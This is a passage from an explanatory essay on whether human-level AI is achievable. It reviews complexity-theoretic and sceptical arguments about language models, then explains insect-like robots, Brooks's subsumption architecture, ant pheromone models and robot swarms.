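Here s is a situation encoded in n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set that a human might display in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, that chance is 1%. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia's probability of success can also be tiny, as long as it meets the same condition.

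van Rooij and colleagues show that if this problem were tractable, a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance would be too. The puzzle supplies examples of strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, efficient program predicts every label perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the puzzle is intractable. The link between the two problems is simple:

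1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat the process enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none exists.

The fast method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist. Like most results of this kind, the proof depends on widely believed but unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

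In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies the flaw in the second step. He explains that the informal argument is about data from human behaviour, while the formal proof allows any data that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle's strings. So the proof shows only that no efficient method learns from *every* such source of data, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s.

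Real data have a lot of structure. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images contain objects made of parts. Learning methods exploit this structure through inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, are particularly suited to natural images. The proof ignores this structure. Guerzhoy shows why that is a problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection for testing image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

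Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can follow encryption procedures with pen and paper, and nobody could learn to predict the output from examples that omit the secret key. But this would show little about intelligence, since another human couldn't predict the output either. Learning may become much easier if the examples include the key and the intermediate steps. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof leaves open whether human-level AI is learnable, and doesn't claim to have proved that it is.

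That seems a decisive reply to the proof, and the behaviour of existing systems supports it. The proof sets a standard only slightly better than chance, and language models predict what people write far better than that. No finite set of results can formally refute a theorem about how difficulty grows, but van Rooij and colleagues apply theirs to the next few decades and to separate capacities such as language and problem-solving. They predict that machines will be "off by light-years" however much they improve, which is hard to reconcile with models that hold convincing conversations and solve research-level mathematics problems.

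They also make a milder prediction, that careful testing will show machines behaving differently from people, and the results so far support it. Astra can solve nearly all of Epoch's hardest problems, but it struggles with office workflows in a way that no human mathematician of that ability would. But a machine doesn't have to make the same mistakes as people to do their work. The theorem also covers only learning from behaviour, so it would not rule out whole brain emulation, which uses information about the brain's structure.

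Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), raises a problem for anyone who thinks that no physical process could produce human-level language in a feasible amount of time, since evolution was a physical process and did so. Such a sceptic must either doubt that P ≠ NP or believe that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps one that observers notice only because they could not have existed without it. The second option is a more extreme form of the objection from luck that Shulman and Bostrom examined. Guerzhoy's argument doesn't show that Dr Ingenia could succeed, because evolution never had to learn from recordings of human behaviour, but it makes a general claim of intractability hard to defend.

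### Is general intelligence a confused goal?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for his early work on digital money, attacked the idea of general intelligence in a 2011 blog essay about the singularity, the supposed point after which people can no longer predict machine progress. He argued that the idea conflicts with the extreme specialisation of a modern economy. Engineers have mechanised human intelligence in small pieces, from arithmetic and logic to accounting and typesetting. Each piece had its own period of rapid growth, and none was general intelligence. Szabo doubted that even humans have general intelligence, and he thought specialised machines would easily outcompete a general one if somebody built it.

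That last prediction has held up poorly for work done in words and code. A single model, Astra, gets leading results in research mathematics, unfamiliar games and software engineering, which Szabo would have expected to need separate machines. Specialised machines are still better at narrow, well-defined tasks. A pocket calculator does arithmetic more reliably than a language model and with less computing power. But a language model can use a calculator program, so a general system can get many of the benefits of specialised ones without outperforming them.

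Szabo was more successful with a prediction about learning. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by trial and selection, and found that they needed an accurate simulation of the task to learn from. He therefore expected much faster progress on tasks that computers can simulate well. Language models avoided part of this problem by learning from text, but their recent gains have been largest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, much as he expected.

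Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes a broader case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog, The Technium, in 2017. He objects to ranking intelligence on a single scale, from mice up to geniuses. Nobody can say which is smarter out of a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it can't do much else that people find clever. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because minds differ along many dimensions. He also argues that human minds are not general-purpose. They are one of many possible kinds, and he expects engineers to build others unlike ours, many of them small and specialised.

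Kelly also argues from engineering trade-offs that no design can be the best at everything, so a general mind can't do each task as well as a specialist. After 200 years of industrial progress, machines can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly claimed that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He supported this with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and the number of ways to sort them into two classes is 2 raised to that number. A full description of the brain's connections might take a few million billion bits, so a brain could carry out at most about 2^(10^15) or 2^(10^16) different sortings. Since 2^1,000,000 has more than 300,000 digits, that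 is a vanishingly small share of the possibilities. LeCun suggested that humans seem general to themselves because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that no finite system can be good at every possible task, but that a brain can in principle learn a huge range of things given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people evolved to hunt and gather, yet invented chess and built airliners. LeCun answered that the dispute was largely about words, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

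LeCun's calculation seems to show that humans are not universal, but Hassabis never claimed they were. Almost all the possible sortings are random lists with no pattern, and nobody would pay a worker to learn one. Hassabis's examples show that humans are much more versatile than any narrow system, and this is consistent with LeCun's calculation.

Neither LeCun's calculation nor Kelly's map of minds shows that machines can't match the human range. If human abilities are only a small part of what is possible, a machine has to cover only that part, which if anything makes the task sound easier. A sceptic who argues that nothing can match humans because humans are specialised too must also assume that human abilities conflict with one another so strongly that no single system can have them all.

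Kelly's trade-offs look like such a premise, but whatever trade-offs exist must permit human versatility. One basic design of brain, running on about 20 watts, can learn to be a lawyer, a plumber or a violinist. Trade-offs might stop a machine with the same resources from doing better than people at everything, but data centres have far more power and memory than a brain, and different copies of a machine can specialise, as people do. LeCun himself expects machines to eventually surpass people in every area where people are intelligent.

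The trade-offs do support the claim that a small specialised machine can be more efficient than a general one, so a firm that needs only one task done may prefer it even if a general one could do the job. That affects which machines spread through the economy, but not whether a general one is possible.

Kelly's objection to copying human thought in silicon also concerns computing resources. The principle that all sufficiently powerful computers can carry out the same computations assumes unlimited time and memory, which real computers lack. Kelly infers that very human-like thought needs something very like human tissue. That may well be true of exact emulation, but it is less convincing for performing tasks competently, since AI agents already finish many tasks several times faster than people.

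Kelly also wrote that he could find no evidence of AI doubling in power at regular intervals. METR's time horizons, a more recent measure, do roughly that, with each doubling taking months. His statement that AI's outputs show no such trend therefore no longer holds, although time horizons don't measure intelligence as a whole, and Kelly could fairly say that the money and computing power behind the models have grown exponentially too.

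### What language models might lack

Many recent objections accept that human-level AI is possible but deny that language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, will reach it. Guerzhoy sorts such objections by the limit they imply. A task might be impossible to compute, take too long to compute, be impossible for the model to represent, or be impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data. Surprisingly many of the objections are about learning, even when they sound like claims of a stronger limit.

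Emily Bender and her co-authors compared language models to "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Guerzhoy interprets this as likening the models to n-grams, simple programs that choose each word based on a fixed number of previous words. An n-gram can't add two arbitrary whole numbers, because the numbers might be longer than the stretch of text it uses. If language models had similar limits, they could not solve new research-level mathematics problems. Astra's results therefore refute the comparison as a claim about what the models can do, but not as a claim about whether they understand anything.

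#### LeCun on errors and world models

LeCun has given a simple mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. Suppose that each word a model produces has a probability e of taking it off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model never recovers. The chance that an answer of n words stays on course is then

P = (1 − e)^n

At an average of one error per thousand words, a 1,000-word answer has about a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-word answer has about one chance in 22,000.

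The 2026 results refute this as a reason to expect a low ceiling. Astra's week-long time horizon would be very hard to explain if errors built up in this way. The formula leaves out a model's ability to recover from mistakes. A model can run a program, detect a failure and fix it, just as a programmer can. Longer tasks are still harder, so errors do accumulate, but much more slowly than the formula predicts.

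LeCun's main objection is that language models lack a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. In 2022 he proposed an alternative design built around such a model. Guerzhoy classes the objection as one about learning, because large enough neural networks can in principle represent a world model, and the question is whether they can learn one from text.

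In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no language model trained on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering what would happen to the object. Text evidently contains more information about the physical world than he thought.

The general objection is harder to judge. To succeed at the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra had to do something close to what LeCun said language models couldn't do, but those games are much simpler and more predictable than a kitchen. We don't yet know whether models like Astra can build equally good world models of messy physical situations.

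#### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data and make things up. He favours hybrid systems that combine them with explicit symbols and rules. In March 2022, he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If that meant progress was about to stall, the next four years proved it wrong. Marcus can point out, though, that today's systems write and run ordinary computer programs as they work. This brings in some of the symbolic machinery he asked for, so their success is not due to neural networks alone.

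His prediction that the models would remain unreliable has held up better. OpenAI's records of its own research work support it for now, but the failure rate is falling quickly, so it is unclear whether unreliability is a permanent limit.

At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about whether AI would manage at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, which is still more than a year away. The tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is relevant to the video game task, although ARC's small puzzle games are much narrower than the full range of commercial games.

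#### Learning on the job

A new employee makes mistakes, gets corrected, and after six months knows things about the firm that no manual contains. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after its developers finish training it. It can use the text it is currently given, called its context, but when a session ends it keeps only what another program has saved. Developers can train a model further on new material, but neural networks trained this way tend to lose some of what they learned before. This weakness explains GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories.

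Models can learn new things after training over short periods, although some sceptics say they can't. Astra learned the rules of ARC's unfamiliar games, and the difference between its two scores suggests that the software around a model can partly make up for the memory it lacks.

Months of work require more memory than the games do. A player has to remember a few rules for a short time, while an experienced employee remembers which client always pays late and why last year's reorganisation failed. METR compared the models it tested to a newly hired contractor, which fits the sceptics' prediction. The 2026 results don't settle whether better notes and longer contexts can close the gap or whether it will take a new way of training.

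#### Physical competence

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours and that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without special training, while no robot can learn either skill as easily. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed more generally in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match toddlers at perception and movement.

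This prediction has been accurate so far. METR's estimate for making coffee is for a 2025 model, but Astra's published successes are also on screens. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, so machines can learn some physical skills well. But learning to drive took vast amounts of driving data and years of engineering, and it didn't give the taxis other physical skills, such as clearing a table.

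If human-level AI means only mental work, none of this counts directly against it. LeCun would say that physical clumsiness is a symptom of a poor world model, which would also hold back mental work. But Astra can do advanced mathematics even though it can't do housework, which makes his view look less likely than it once did, at least for desk work.

#### The 2025 AAAI survey

Many researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This does not mean they thought AGI was impossible, and many of them presumably work on the alternatives they think it needs.

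The results of 2026 have not settled their prediction. Models have improved faster than many researchers expected, but by most of the stricter definitions none has reached AGI. It is also unclear what would refute the prediction. Scaling, narrowly defined, means training the same kind of model with more data and computing power. Developers have done that, but they have also trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, given them tools, and built software to manage their memory. If a successor to Astra met every definition of AGI, the sceptical majority could still say that scaling alone had not produced it.

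## What insect-like machines are and what they can do

No robot can yet match a ten-year-old at clearing a table, but an ant can cross rough ground, find food and carry it home with a brain smaller than a grain of sand. In the 1980s some roboticists decided to build machines that act like insects first, then work towards more complex ones. Their robots needed very little computing power and did more than most people expected.

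### Finite-state machines

A simple cleaning robot makes a good example of a finite-state machine. It might have just three states:

| State | What the robot does | What makes it switch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Drives forward and sweeps | Low battery: go to Return. Bump: go to Turn |
| Turn | Backs away and rotates | Two seconds pass: go to Clean |
| Return | Drives towards the charger's signal, then charges | Bump: go to Turn. Full battery: go to Clean |

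Any other input does not change the state. The robot has no map of the room and keeps no record of where it has been.

Suppose the robot hits a chair on its way to the charger. It switches to Turn and then to Clean, so its state no longer shows that it was going to charge. But its battery is still low, so it switches straight back to Return without having to remember what it was doing.

This works only for facts the robot's sensors can detect. If the robot had to remember which of 20 identical-looking rooms it had already cleaned, it would need a different state for each of the 2^20 (over a million) combinations of clean and dirty rooms. A laptop is technically a finite-state machine too, since its memory is finite, but it has far too many states for anyone to list. Insect-like machines have few enough states that their designers can write down every rule.

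### Brooks's walking robot

Early mobile robots, such as Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, used their sensors to build a model of the world, planned a route through the model and only then moved. Brooks (1991) complains in *Intelligence Without Reason* that they were extremely slow, even though they had the best computers available and worked in specially prepared rooms where almost nothing moved. Most of the computing time went into perception and building the model.

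Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the subsumption architecture, which controls a robot without a world model or a planner. It is a stack of layers that connect sensors to motors. Each layer is a network of finite-state machines with built-in timers. The lowest layer works on its own, and the designer adds new layers without changing the old ones. A new layer can inhibit an older one by blocking its messages, or suppress it by replacing those messages with its own. In Brooks's walking robot, each intervention lasts less than a tenth of a second, so the older behaviour resumes unless the higher layer keeps sending messages.

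That robot, Genghis, had six legs, was about 35 centimetres long and weighed about a kilogram. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, describes its eight layers:

| Layer | Machines added | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standing up | 12 | Holds the legs in a standing position |
| Simple walking | 20 | Walks, but takes no account of the ground |
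| Force balancing | 12 | Eases a leg back when it presses too hard on something |
| Leg lifting | 6 | Lifts a leg higher if it met resistance on its last swing |
| Whiskers | 2 | Lifts a front leg higher after a whisker touches an obstacle |
| Pitch stabilisation | 2 | Keeps heavily loaded legs from giving way when the body tilts |
| Prowling | 2 | Walks only when heat sensors detect movement nearby |
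| Steered prowling | 1 | Turns towards the movement |

That makes 57 machines, 48 of which are six identical copies of an eight-machine leg controller. Only five have any central role.

Walking needs only the first two layers. When a leg is up, one reflex swings it forward and another puts it down. A central machine adds up how far forward all six legs are and nudges them until the total is zero. If one leg swings forward by five units, the other five each move back by about one. Those legs are on the ground, so the body moves forward. A second central machine triggers the legs to lift, either three at a time or one after another. The program never calculates where a foot should land.

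This version walked, but it rocked badly on rough ground. Brooks tested it on a flat surface with a single obstacle five centimetres high. The standard deviation of the sensor's forward and backward tilt readings was 3.59 with simple walking, 2.33 with force balancing and 1.92 after he added pitch stabilisation. The extra layers nearly halved the rocking. The complete robot needed only about 11 kilobytes of memory.

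With all eight layers, Genghis could follow a slowly walking person. The steering machine did this by shortening the backward swing of the legs on the side where the sensors detected movement. None of the robot's machines represented a person or a chase, though an onlooker might think it wanted to catch someone.

Brooks calls such behaviour emergent because it results from many small reflexes interacting with each other and the world. The philosopher Vincent Müller is sceptical, pointing out in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (2007) that Brooks's designers kept adjusting their robots until they behaved as desired. Genghis needed very little intelligence partly because designing it took a lot of human intelligence. This matters for the economic question because the designers would have had to repeat that work to give Genghis a different job.

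### Toy cars and soda cans

Two of the MIT robots, Tom and Jerry, were a test of how little computing the method needed. *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (Brooks and Flynn, 1989) describes them as toy cars with four sensors, each of which could detect only whether something was close. Their whole program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates, the basic switches of a digital circuit. They could wander, avoid obstacles and chase moving objects. One layer drew a car towards its target and another stopped it from hitting anything, so the car followed at a short distance, although no rule specified that distance.

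Herbert, a larger robot with 24 slow processors and an arm, had a more useful job. It wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks, as follows:

1. A laser scanner detects something shaped like a desk, and the robot drives towards it.
2. From close up, the scanner is more likely to detect something shaped like a can, and the robot turns to face it.
3. The robot is now standing still, which makes the arm reach out and search.
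4. The can breaks a beam of infrared light between the fingers, and the hand closes.

The parts of the program that carry out these steps don't exchange information about what they have done. Each one reacts to what it can sense, including changes the others have caused. If somebody puts a can into the hand, the hand closes and the arm pulls back, just as they would after a successful search. A robot following a detailed plan might have to detect that the plan no longer applied and make a new one.

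Brooks and Flynn summarise the idea by saying that the world is a good model of itself. That is true of a can in front of the robot Herbert. But Herbert can't sense that the can's owner is saving it for an art project, so it would take the can.

### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon had already suggested why such simple machines might look clever. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he imagines watching an ant cross a beach. It climbs one slope at an angle, goes around a pebble and follows a path that would be hard to describe geometrically. But the ant has only a general sense of where home is, and deals with obstacles as it meets them. Simon attributes the path's complexity mostly to the beach. He thinks a small robot with a few similar rules would behave much the same way.

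Simon then makes the same claim about people, that their behaviour is complex mainly because their environment is. He counts a person's memory as part of the environment, which makes the claim much less radical than it sounds. Everything a surgeon learned in medical school is then part of the environment, and only the basic machinery of thought has to be simple. Even if he is right, anyone who wants a machine to replace the surgeon still has to provide the medical knowledge.

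The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, objected to the whole approach, citing Simon's ant as an example of how scientists knowingly simplify reality and then treat the simplified version as complete (Weizenbaum, 1975). This is a reasonable worry about Simon's view of people, but it matters less to a robot builder, who only needs the robot to behave well in a particular place.

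But Simon notes that the ant is easy to trap in a long detour, because it doesn't look beyond the next obstacle. A simple machine whose success depends on its surroundings can likewise fail badly when somebody moves it.

### How ants choose a path

Ants also change their surroundings in ways that help other ants. As they walk between the nest and food, many species leave a scented chemical called a pheromone, which other ants tend to follow. Biologists use the term stigmergy for coordination through marks left in a shared environment. It lets a colony solve problems that no single ant could, without any ant giving orders.

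In the classic experiment, Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, worked with a bridge that had two branches of equal length. The ants used both branches about equally at first, but after a while nearly all of them used the same one. Jean-Louis Deneubourg's rule for the chance that the next ant takes branch A is

P(A) = (k + A)^n / [(k + A)^n + (k + B)^n]

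A and B are the numbers of ants that have already taken each branch, k sets how much pheromone it takes to influence an ant, and n sets how strongly ants favour the better-marked branch. The values k = 20 and n = 2 fit the experiments well. If ten ants have taken A and none has taken B, the chance that the next ant takes A is 30² / (30² + 20²), or about 0.69. If a hundred have taken A and none B, it is about 0.97.

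If the exponent n were 1, the chance after ten ants would be 0.60, and the feedback would be too weak to make the colony settle on one branch. With n = 2, a small lead that arises by chance usually grows until almost every ant takes the same branch, even though the other is just as good.

*Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) describes an experiment in which ants could reach food by two branches of different lengths. Ants that happen to take the shorter branch reach the food and return sooner, so that branch collects pheromone faster at the start. The feedback then amplifies this lead until most of the ants use the shorter branch, without any of them comparing the two. But when the researchers opened the short branch only after the ants had used the long one for half an hour, the colony mostly stayed on the long one because its pheromone trail was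 already too strong.

The rule describes colonies better than it describes individual ants. Researchers chose k and n to match the behavior of whole colonies. Others later tracked individual Argentine ants and found that they respond more simply, with each ant turning roughly in proportion to the relative difference in pheromone between its left and right sides.

The shape of the path affects the ants too. The biologist Guy Theraulaz and his co-workers watched Argentine ants at forks in a network of tunnels. The ants chose each side equally often when the fork was symmetrical, but about two-thirds took the branch that needed the smaller turn when it wasn't. So in a network with suitable angles, ants can tend to go the right way before there is pheromone to follow, much as Simon would have expected.

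#### From ants to delivery routes

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Marco Dorigo turned pheromone trails into a method for finding short routes, known as ant colony optimisation. A delivery firm could use it to plan a van's round:

1. Many virtual ants each build a complete route. At each stop, an ant picks its next link at random, but is more likely to pick one that is short or has a lot of pheromone.
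2. The program measures each finished route and adds pheromone to its links. Shorter routes get more.
3. Some of the pheromone on every link evaporates.
4. A new group of ants sets out, and the process repeats.

The amount of pheromone τ on a link changes according to

τ ← (1 − ρ)τ + Σ Q/L

where ρ is the fraction that evaporates each round, L is the length of a route that used the link, Q is a constant, and the sum covers all the ants that used the link in that round. Suppose that Q is 100, half the pheromone evaporates each round, and one ant takes a 10-kilometre route while another takes a separate 20-kilometre one. The short route gains 10 units per round and the long one gains 5. If this continued, their levels would settle at 20 and 10. In practice the difference soon attracts more ants to the shorter route, so the gap gets wider. Evaporation also helps the program abandon a poor early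 choice, which the real ants on the long branch found difficult.

The method often finds good routes, though it doesn't guarantee the best one, and engineers have adapted it to direct traffic through communication networks. It isn't really an insect-like machine, because each virtual ant stores its whole route and the program has the exact length of every route. Dorigo copied the colony's feedback but ran it on an ordinary computer with plenty of memory.

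### Swarms of robots

Some ants coordinate by touch. When an army ant reaches a gap in its path, it slows down, and the ants behind walk over it. According to Quanta Magazine, one rule is that an ant stays still when it feels others walking on its back. More ants reach the gap and do the same, until their bodies form a bridge. When researchers slowly widened the gap, a bridge collapsed and the ants rebuilt it.

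Building robots that cooperate like this is harder than simulating them, because real robots slip, collide and break down. In 2014 Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard University presented TERMES, a team of small robots inspired by termites. The robots carry bricks, climb the structure they are building and add to it. They don't communicate, and each can sense only the bricks and robots nearby. A robot checks the partly finished wall to determine whether it can place its brick, so the robots coordinate through the structure. If one breaks down, the others can carry on.

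The team built small structures with three robots, but the method doesn't depend on that number. A separate program does the difficult reasoning once, before any robot moves. A user gives it a picture of the finished building, and it works out which way robots should travel across each part so that they never block a space that still needs a brick. The robots then follow these traffic rules.

The same year, Nagpal and other colleagues got 1,024 coin-sized robots called Kilobots to arrange themselves into shapes such as a star. This took about twelve hours. Each Kilobot had a copy of the target shape and estimated its own position from its neighbours' signals. This requires more computing than an insect-like machine needs to avoid a chair leg, but still very little for a robot.

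Brooks and Flynn suggested much bigger swarms, made by manufacturing whole robots on silicon, like computer chips, and scattering them over another planet. These "gnat robots" would hop about at random, looking for a particular chemical. Any robot that found it would stop and uncover a tiny reflector, and a spacecraft overhead would use a laser to count the reflections and make a map. It would hardly matter if many of the robots failed. The job needs a large number of robots but almost no intelligence, because each one only has to detect whether the chemical is present.

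Brooks and Flynn thought it would be possible within a few years to invade a planet with millions of tiny robots at modest cost. More than 35 years later nobody has done it, and NASA's latest Mars rover, Perseverance, is a single machine weighing about a tonne. Tiny robots are becoming more feasible, though. In 2025 researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced swimming robots a fraction of a millimetre across, with their own light-powered computers and temperature sensors. A robot signals its temperature reading by wiggling in a pattern that people decode under a microscope. These robots are close to what Brooks and Flynn imagined, except that they have to stay in liquid and near a light source.

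### What real insects can learn

Real insects are much more capable than insect-like machines. Honeybees, ants and fruit flies can all learn, even though they have few neurons. A honeybee has just under a million, an ant perhaps a quarter of a million, and the fruit fly whose wiring researchers have mapped even fewer.

Desert ants find their way home from a winding search by tracking how far and in which direction they have gone. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues showed that the ants measure distance by their steps. They let ants walk to food, then glued stilts to their legs. These ants took the usual number of steps home, but each step was longer, so they walked well past the nest. Ants with shortened legs stopped too early. This navigation depends on a memory of the journey, which pure reflexes can't provide.

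Bees can also learn from each other. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to roll a small ball to a target for a sugary reward. Other bees watched a trained bee move the ball furthest from the target. When their turn came, most of them used a closer ball, even if it was a different colour, so they had improved on the movements they had seen rather than copying them exactly.

An earlier experiment suggests that bees can learn an abstract relation. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues showed honeybees a colour and rewarded them for then choosing the same colour. The bees went on to match patterns they had never seen in training, and some transferred the rule from smells to colours. In 2018 a simple computer model of a bee's brain learned the task by a simpler method than forming a general idea of "same". Its neurons responded less strongly to a stimulus it had just received,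 so the model could use a weak response as a sign that two stimuli matched. We don't know whether bees do it this way. If they do, abilities that look conceptual might need much less machinery than people assume.

Guido de Croon, of Delft University of Technology, and colleagues argue in a 2022 review in *Science Robotics* that robot builders should learn from insects' efficiency. Halfacree summarises the review in *Autonomous Robots' AI Should Take Inspiration From the World of Insects*. Small robots can't carry the batteries and computers that a driverless car can, and the researchers doubt that better chips alone will solve the problem. They want engineers to look for methods that need less computing. Their own examples include Sniffy Bug, a swarm of small drones that searches for gas leaks, and AntBot, which navigates by the polarisation of light from the sky, as desert ants do.

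In 2024 de Croon's group gave a 56-gram drone an insect-like way to retrace its route. The drone stored small images at intervals and measured its movement between them. It could follow a 100-metre route using less than a kilobyte of memory to store it. Robot bodies have improved more slowly. A flapping robot that MIT researchers presented in 2025 weighs less than a gram and can hover for about 17 minutes, much longer than earlier robots of its size. But unlike a bee, it gets its power through a wire and relies on cameras in the laboratory to track its position.

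### How far can a machine get without concepts?

Brooks argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* that people spend most of their day on routine activity in a fairly safe but changing world, with little planning or problem-solving. If so, insect-like robots such as Herbert might be most of the way to human abilities.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh disagreed. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), he questions whether 97% of human activity is free of concepts, as he takes Brooks to be claiming. For Kirsh, having a concept means recognising what different things have in common and being able to combine that idea with others, including in thoughts about things that aren't there. Someone who has the concept "red" can wonder whether a car she hasn't seen yet will be red.

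Kirsh accepts that people can do some surprisingly complicated things, like jigsaw puzzles, without such thoughts. A player needs sharp eyes, but each piece either fits or doesn't, and placing one correctly never makes it harder to place another. Such tasks suit Brooks's robots because all the information the robots need is in front of them and mistakes are easy to undo.

Many ordinary tasks aren't like this. Someone making tea for guests has to know how many are coming, and stack the tray so that it will survive the walk to the living room. Other tasks involve predicting what people will do, following advice or preparing for something that hasn't happened yet. In all these cases the robot can't sense what matters at the moment when it has to act. Kirsh adds three more general arguments:

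- Perception: people pick up unfamiliar objects by judging their weight and balance from how they look. A robot without such general judgements would need an enormous table matching every kind of object with a grip.
- Learning: a robot that finds cola cans by looking for a streak of red on something shiny has learned nothing that helps it find a coffee cup. Seeing the two as similar requires a more abstract description, such as "a container you can hold in one hand".
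- Control: a robot with many competing goals has to weigh them against each other, and a robot whose usual method fails has to work out why. A fixed order of priorities can't cover every case.

Brooks could reply that memory and reasoning are too slow for most actions in the real world. Kirsh answers that people choose among dozens of words in a fraction of a second as they speak, which surely involves concepts. That seems right, and it shows that conceptual thought can be fast, but not that walking or catching a ball involves it.

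Müller thinks Brooks was really rejecting a central controller that makes all the decisions, not representation. Toto, one of the MIT robots, did use a representation, for example. It built a simple map as it wandered and could tell where it was on the map. Rejecting a central controller is more defensible than rejecting representation, since a brain doesn't seem to have a single controller. On this reading, Kirsh's arguments don't rule out a decentralised machine with concepts, but they do count against the idea that a designer could reach human abilities just by adding more reflexes. Brooks's later work gives Kirsh some support. In 1993 Brooks's group started building Cog, a humanoid robot meant to develop more human-like abilities. It learned to follow faces and reach for objects, but when the project ended about ten years later it was far less capable than a small child.

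The 97% figure doesn't settle much because, as Kirsh points out, it depends on how you count abilities. Even if it were right, an employer would want to know where the other 3% occurs. A machine that could handle 97 of a job's 100 steps would still get stuck three times whenever it did the job.

Stocking a supermarket shelf is a good task for Brooks's approach. One layer could stop the robot from hitting people, another could follow a line along the aisle, and a third could look for a gap and slide a box in until it touched the back of the shelf. Putting one box in the right place doesn't make the next one harder to place. The robot would still have trouble with a torn packet or a jar that a customer had left in the wrong place, but it could stop and call a member of staff.

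Clearing a stranger's kitchen is much harder. The robot finds a pan of soup on the stove and has to decide whether it's tonight's dinner or last night's leftovers. If it's leftovers, the robot has to move several other things to fit it in the fridge. It also has to look inside the cupboards to work out where the plates go. Then the owner calls from the next room that the blue bowl belongs to a neighbour. A designer could write a rule for any one of these problems after thinking of it, but the designer has never seen this kitchen. Reflexes would still help the robot grip a plate or keep its arm away from a hot pan, but it couldn't use them to decide what to do with the soup.

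A supermarket can also make stocking shelves easier for robots by standardising its boxes, painting lines on its floor and giving every product its own slot. These changes can help thousands of identical robots at once, whereas a homeowner is unlikely to rebuild a kitchen for a single robot.

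## The case that simple machines in large numbers could be enough

A supermarket that paints lines on its floor for thousands of shelf-stocking robots is a small example of how simple machines might change an economy. The general argument has four premises:

1. People can rearrange most work until a simple machine can do it.
2. Large numbers of cheap copies make up for the weakness of each machine.
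3. The machines' surroundings, or a market, can coordinate them, so no machine has to understand the whole job.
4. Fast growth depends on machines that build more machines, which doesn't take much intelligence.

A recent version of this view appears in *Myth* (2026), a web page by RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts disruptive technologies. It argues that machines can take over labour without AGI, because employers need particular tasks done, such as folding laundry or welding a seam, and a collection of narrow systems in robot bodies could do them. Its main example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but can't do anything else.

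AlphaFold's role is simple, but it is a large neural network that learned from well over a hundred thousand known protein structures, so its success is little evidence of what finite-state machines could do. The think tank RethinkX also expects that by the 2040s machines will do virtually everything people do, better and more cheaply. A collection of machines with that range would pass Nilsson's employment test, so by his standard RethinkX is forecasting human-level AI. The bolder claim, that machines with simple mechanisms could cause an economic shift, needs different evidence.

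### Changing the work to suit the machine

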